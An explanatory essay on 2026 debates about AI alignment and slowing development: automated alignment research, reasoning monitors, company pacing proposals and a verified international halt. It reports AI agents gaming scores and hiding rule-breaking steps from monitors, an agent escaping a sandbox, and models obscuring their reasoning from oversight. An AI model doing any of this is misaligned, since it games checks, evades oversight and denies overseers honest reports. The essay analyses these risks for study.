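The best results so far come from problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 against ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

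Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best method for each failure closed between 26 percent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

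For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20 percent. But only the agents could test an idea and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison more as evidence for a division of labour than as a contest. People would choose or build the benchmarks, and agents would search for methods.

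They also chose measurable failures partly because work on them is safer to automate, since a benchmark rather than a fallible person determines whether a fix works. Even so, their monitors caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by luck, and some hid a step that broke the rules. This cheating is a small-scale version of the circularity problem. The 2.4 percent excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

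Much of alignment research has no benchmark, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that had clearly different scores and on which the researchers were confident. They estimated that another human expert would agree with the researchers' preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even that result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general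 tests of AI agents.

The human figures may be more worrying for the plan. Before discussion, the experts agreed with one another only about 53 percent of the time, and the 77 percent applies to pairs selected for being clear. They were judging proposals, and finished experiments should be easier to judge. Still, the reply that checking is easier than producing assumes that experts can recognise good alignment research, and in this study they often disagreed about it even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

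### Why alignment is hard to verify

Researchers also need to know whether good behaviour in training will continue elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some of it does. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so developers who looked only at the test would have thought that both approaches worked.

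Pachocki considers this kind of generalisation the central challenge of alignment, and sorts current training methods into two broad classes. One rewards good behaviour while a model learns to achieve goals, usually by having another AI grade the model's actions against written principles. This works well in the average case but depends on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of their training.

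The other class relies on what a model absorbed from its original training text. Developers add material that encourages good conduct, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it has already learned to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues' stories and documents take a similar approach. Pachocki's concern is that if developers then train such a model hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

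Since neither class is reliable, Pachocki argues that checking the result may matter even more than the training. OpenAI's main method has been to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company rewards the outcome of that reasoning and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in it.

According to OpenAI's evaluations, this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the two separate. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to recover some of the lost visibility by training monitors that read a model's internal activity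 directly. But he thinks a satisfactory theory of how training generalises is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. That brings back the circularity problem, because researchers would need such a theory most when deciding whether to trust that AI.

Anthropic is in a similar position. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, responded to a colleague's resignation by writing that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to solve it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger also gave a personal estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 percent. The remark about the plan is more informative because Hubinger made it after Chen and colleagues had published their results, and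 evidently did not think automated research amounted to a plan yet.

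## What AI company leaders propose, and whether waiting is possible

AI company leaders have usually justified building systems they do not yet know how to align by saying that someone else would build them anyway. In OpenAI's *governance of superintelligence* in 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever said they were going ahead because they expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world and thought it would be very hard to stop, since building it became cheaper every year and more people were trying. Anthropic concluded the same year that if powerful AI was coming regardless, developers who cared about safety should be at the front. Musk has also indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

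This reasoning can be sound for each company and still bad for all of them together. No company can stop the others by leaving, but each one that stays is among the rivals that the others cite as a reason to stay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that a careful company in the lead can pull rivals towards better practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take more interest in that practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence while setting a safety standard that he considers far too low.

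### Amodei's case for slowing down

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that investing in safety was not enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a similar group of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

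He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or hack in any serious way. He thinks using them to study dangerous AI would have been like using bacteria to study human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what goes wrong, so he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His argument for slowing down relies on iteration, since researchers now have models worth testing. Yudkowsky wants a halt because he doubts the results of those tests will carry over to more capable models.

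Amodei proposes three steps, which he calls pacing:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

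In November he also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement or understanding, while allowing the more routine AI help that companies already get. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

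Anthropic itself adopted only 14 days. It also delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety and security work had not progressed enough. The delay let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

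The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models come between full recursive self-improvement and a system nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei says would be valuable. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using older models to improve the next one during each wait. The number of generations is a guess, but Anthropic's current rule adds much less time than its chief executive thinks the industry needs.

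### Altman and Brockman's limits

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote in April that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to solve alignment problems sufficiently before going further. On 30 November, he and Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is sensible because Pachocki thinks OpenAI's main monitoring method is becoming less reliable.

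Their suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Companies can use this one number to compare models if they test on the same text. But it is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were already worse at predicting the next word than small language models that could do little else well. Two models with similar perplexity can also differ greatly in what they can do once developers train them to use tools and pursue long tasks.

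Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. How strict the plan is depends on these details. If the first limit were close to today's models and independent scientists judged the safeguards, the plan would resemble the prohibition in the October 2025 Statement. If the limit were distant and companies judged their own safeguards, the plan might change nothing for years. OpenAI has shown some willingness to slow down. It says it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox.

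### The other leaders and the employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not commit anyone to doing so.

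Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Musk said in 2025 that he thought superhuman AI would probably be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it were not. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" and would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, sounded more worried when he signed the employees' statement. He wrote that AI was progressing at a rate "our society might not be ready for".

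Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence as its first product. He also signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, commenting that the measures it describes would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Some observers doubt that the companies' proposals are sincere. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's later delay is some evidence against his view, but a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

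### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said when signing *Pacing the Frontier* that going slower would help, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A simple example shows how much trust a joint slowdown would require. Suppose two developers each assign a value of 4 to a joint slowdown, 3 to racing while the other slows, 2 to both racing, and 0 to slowing alone. If a developer thinks the other will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is better only when *p* is above two thirds, so both developers will race if each thinks the other is less likely than that to slow, even though both prefer a joint slowdown.

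In this case, reliable inspection can solve the problem. Amodei's embedded evaluators are therefore more important than his 14 days, because they could let competitors see whether a company was keeping its promise. But if a developer values racing ahead alone at 5, perhaps because it expects to dominate the market, racing is its better choice whatever the other does, and an agreement needs penalties as well as inspection. Nobody outside the companies knows which set of values better describes their leaders.

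A writer for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei could not simply meet and agree to pause. They could do more than they have, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, and a pact among four companies would not bind Meta or Chinese developers. Governments could help with both problems by permitting safety agreements and applying the same rules to everyone.

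Häggström thinks a company should stop even if nobody follows, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Scott Alexander has criticized the idea of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it. Such a stop would probably gain little time directly. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The case for a company stopping on its own therefore depends mostly on whether the shock would persuade governments to act.

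### The United States and China

American officials have argued that pausing would hand the lead to China. Sacks and two colleagues titled their July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and wrote that it was imperative for the United States and its allies to win. Two months earlier, Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a joint pause that each side could verify.

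A slowdown in the United States alone might slow China somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American models and algorithms, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. How much this would slow China depends on how much of its progress comes from copying. An American slowdown would not stop a Chinese developer that had its own methods and enough chips.

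Senior Chinese scientists have publicly supported limits on AI. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Bengio, Hinton and other Western researchers in proposing "red lines". One, similar to Amodei's later speed limit, was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. At another meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that countries could verify and called on developers to provide evidence of safety before deployment.

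Chinese officials have described the risks in similar terms but have not proposed a halt. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that countries could not accelerate with confidence unless the brakes worked, and in July Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. It is hard to tell how much China would give up for an agreement, because its officials also want to catch up with the United States.

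In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the announcement. A hotline would not limit anyone's AI development, but Scher and colleagues would begin with trust-building measures like this.

### How a verified halt would work

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, and their draft agreement is one of the most detailed designs for a prohibition. It differs from the companies' plans in what it stops and in who would control it:

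| Plan | What would stop | What would continue | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | Using a new leading model to improve later ones during a waiting period | Training and other research, at a slower pace | Companies for now, with outside evaluators; later a government agency |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Passing a capability threshold before showing safeguards | Development below the threshold | Companies would agree on limits; no enforcer named |
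| Scher and colleagues' prohibition | Large training runs and research that advances towards superintelligence | Use of existing models, and safe specialised AI such as self-driving cars | A council led by the United States and China |

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so companies could keep using models of that kind but could not train new ones at that scale.

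To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. They would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power-consumption data and surprise inspections, and track new chips from the few factories that can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially need physical access to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later do some of this checking.

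Counting chips is not enough, because better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their rated speed in low-precision arithmetic would need about two years to train a model with 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on more powerful AI. Governments would interview the relevant researchers, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people, and protect whistleblowers.

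A country could leave the agreement openly, and because it would keep its chips, it might build a dangerous system before others could stop it. The other members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Secret state projects and new kinds of AI that need far fewer chips are also dangers. Critics such as Ball also fear the power the agreement would give governments. Scher and colleagues accept that rulers could abuse that power, but think that a few people controlling a superintelligence would be worse.

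Delay has probably made the design harder to carry out. Its creators thought in 2025 that it would be sufficient if countries adopted it then. But they warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would need more intrusive controls, and would have to monitor how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported. The halt would therefore have to cover some uses of existing models.

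The conditions for lifting the halt might include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades, and they admit that governments do not yet have the political will to begin.

### What a year's delay costs

If superintelligence would save lives, waiting also means that more people die. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of humanity. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and only people alive today count, each equally. About 0.75 percent of them would then die during a year's delay, so the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation.

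The exact figure is slightly lower, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would not have saved those 60 million people. If the current risk is *r* and the yearly death rate is *d*, the break-even reduction is *d*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *d*). With a risk of 10 percent, it is 0.68 percentage points.

Whether to wait therefore depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and each year of research removes a fifth of what remains. The first year lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, the eighth by 0.84 and the ninth by 0.67. On these assumptions, people should wait eight years and then build, even though a risk of about 3.4 percent would remain. If research removed almost none of the risk, waiting would not be worth it on this calculation, however high the risk was.

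Delay is easier to justify if superintelligence would bring smaller benefits. If it would prevent only half of all deaths, a year's delay would break even by cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.375 percentage points. Most people who die in a given year are old, so if superintelligence merely let people live out a normal lifespan, those who died waiting would lose fewer years on average than those killed in an extinction.

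Counting future people changes the result much more. If extinction would also prevent ten future lives for every person alive today, and those lives count equally, the break-even reduction falls to about 0.07 points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, with enough future people at stake, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

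In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately counts only existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, superintelligence raises people's average remaining life from about 40 years to 1,400, so building it increases life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97 percent. But this model compares building superintelligence with never having it, and most supporters of a delay don't propose never having it. If people can wait and build a safer system later, the relevant comparison is between the lives lost during the wait and the reduction in risk.

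Bostrom makes this comparison in his more detailed models, which allow for safety progress. Under many assumptions, the best strategy in these models is to move quickly to AI of roughly human ability and then pause briefly before full deployment. That is fairly close to Amodei's view that time is most valuable once there are capable models to study. The strategy requires developers to know when to stop and be able to do so, which is harder if AI is already accelerating its own development. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. In the online version of the paper, Bostrom cautions that he leaves out the perspective of minimising existential risk and other factors that would matter to an overall decision.

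Accelerationists such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argue that slowing AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented, and that technological progress has been the main source of human welfare. They also expect competition and adaptation to handle the dangers better than governments with the power to slow everyone down would.
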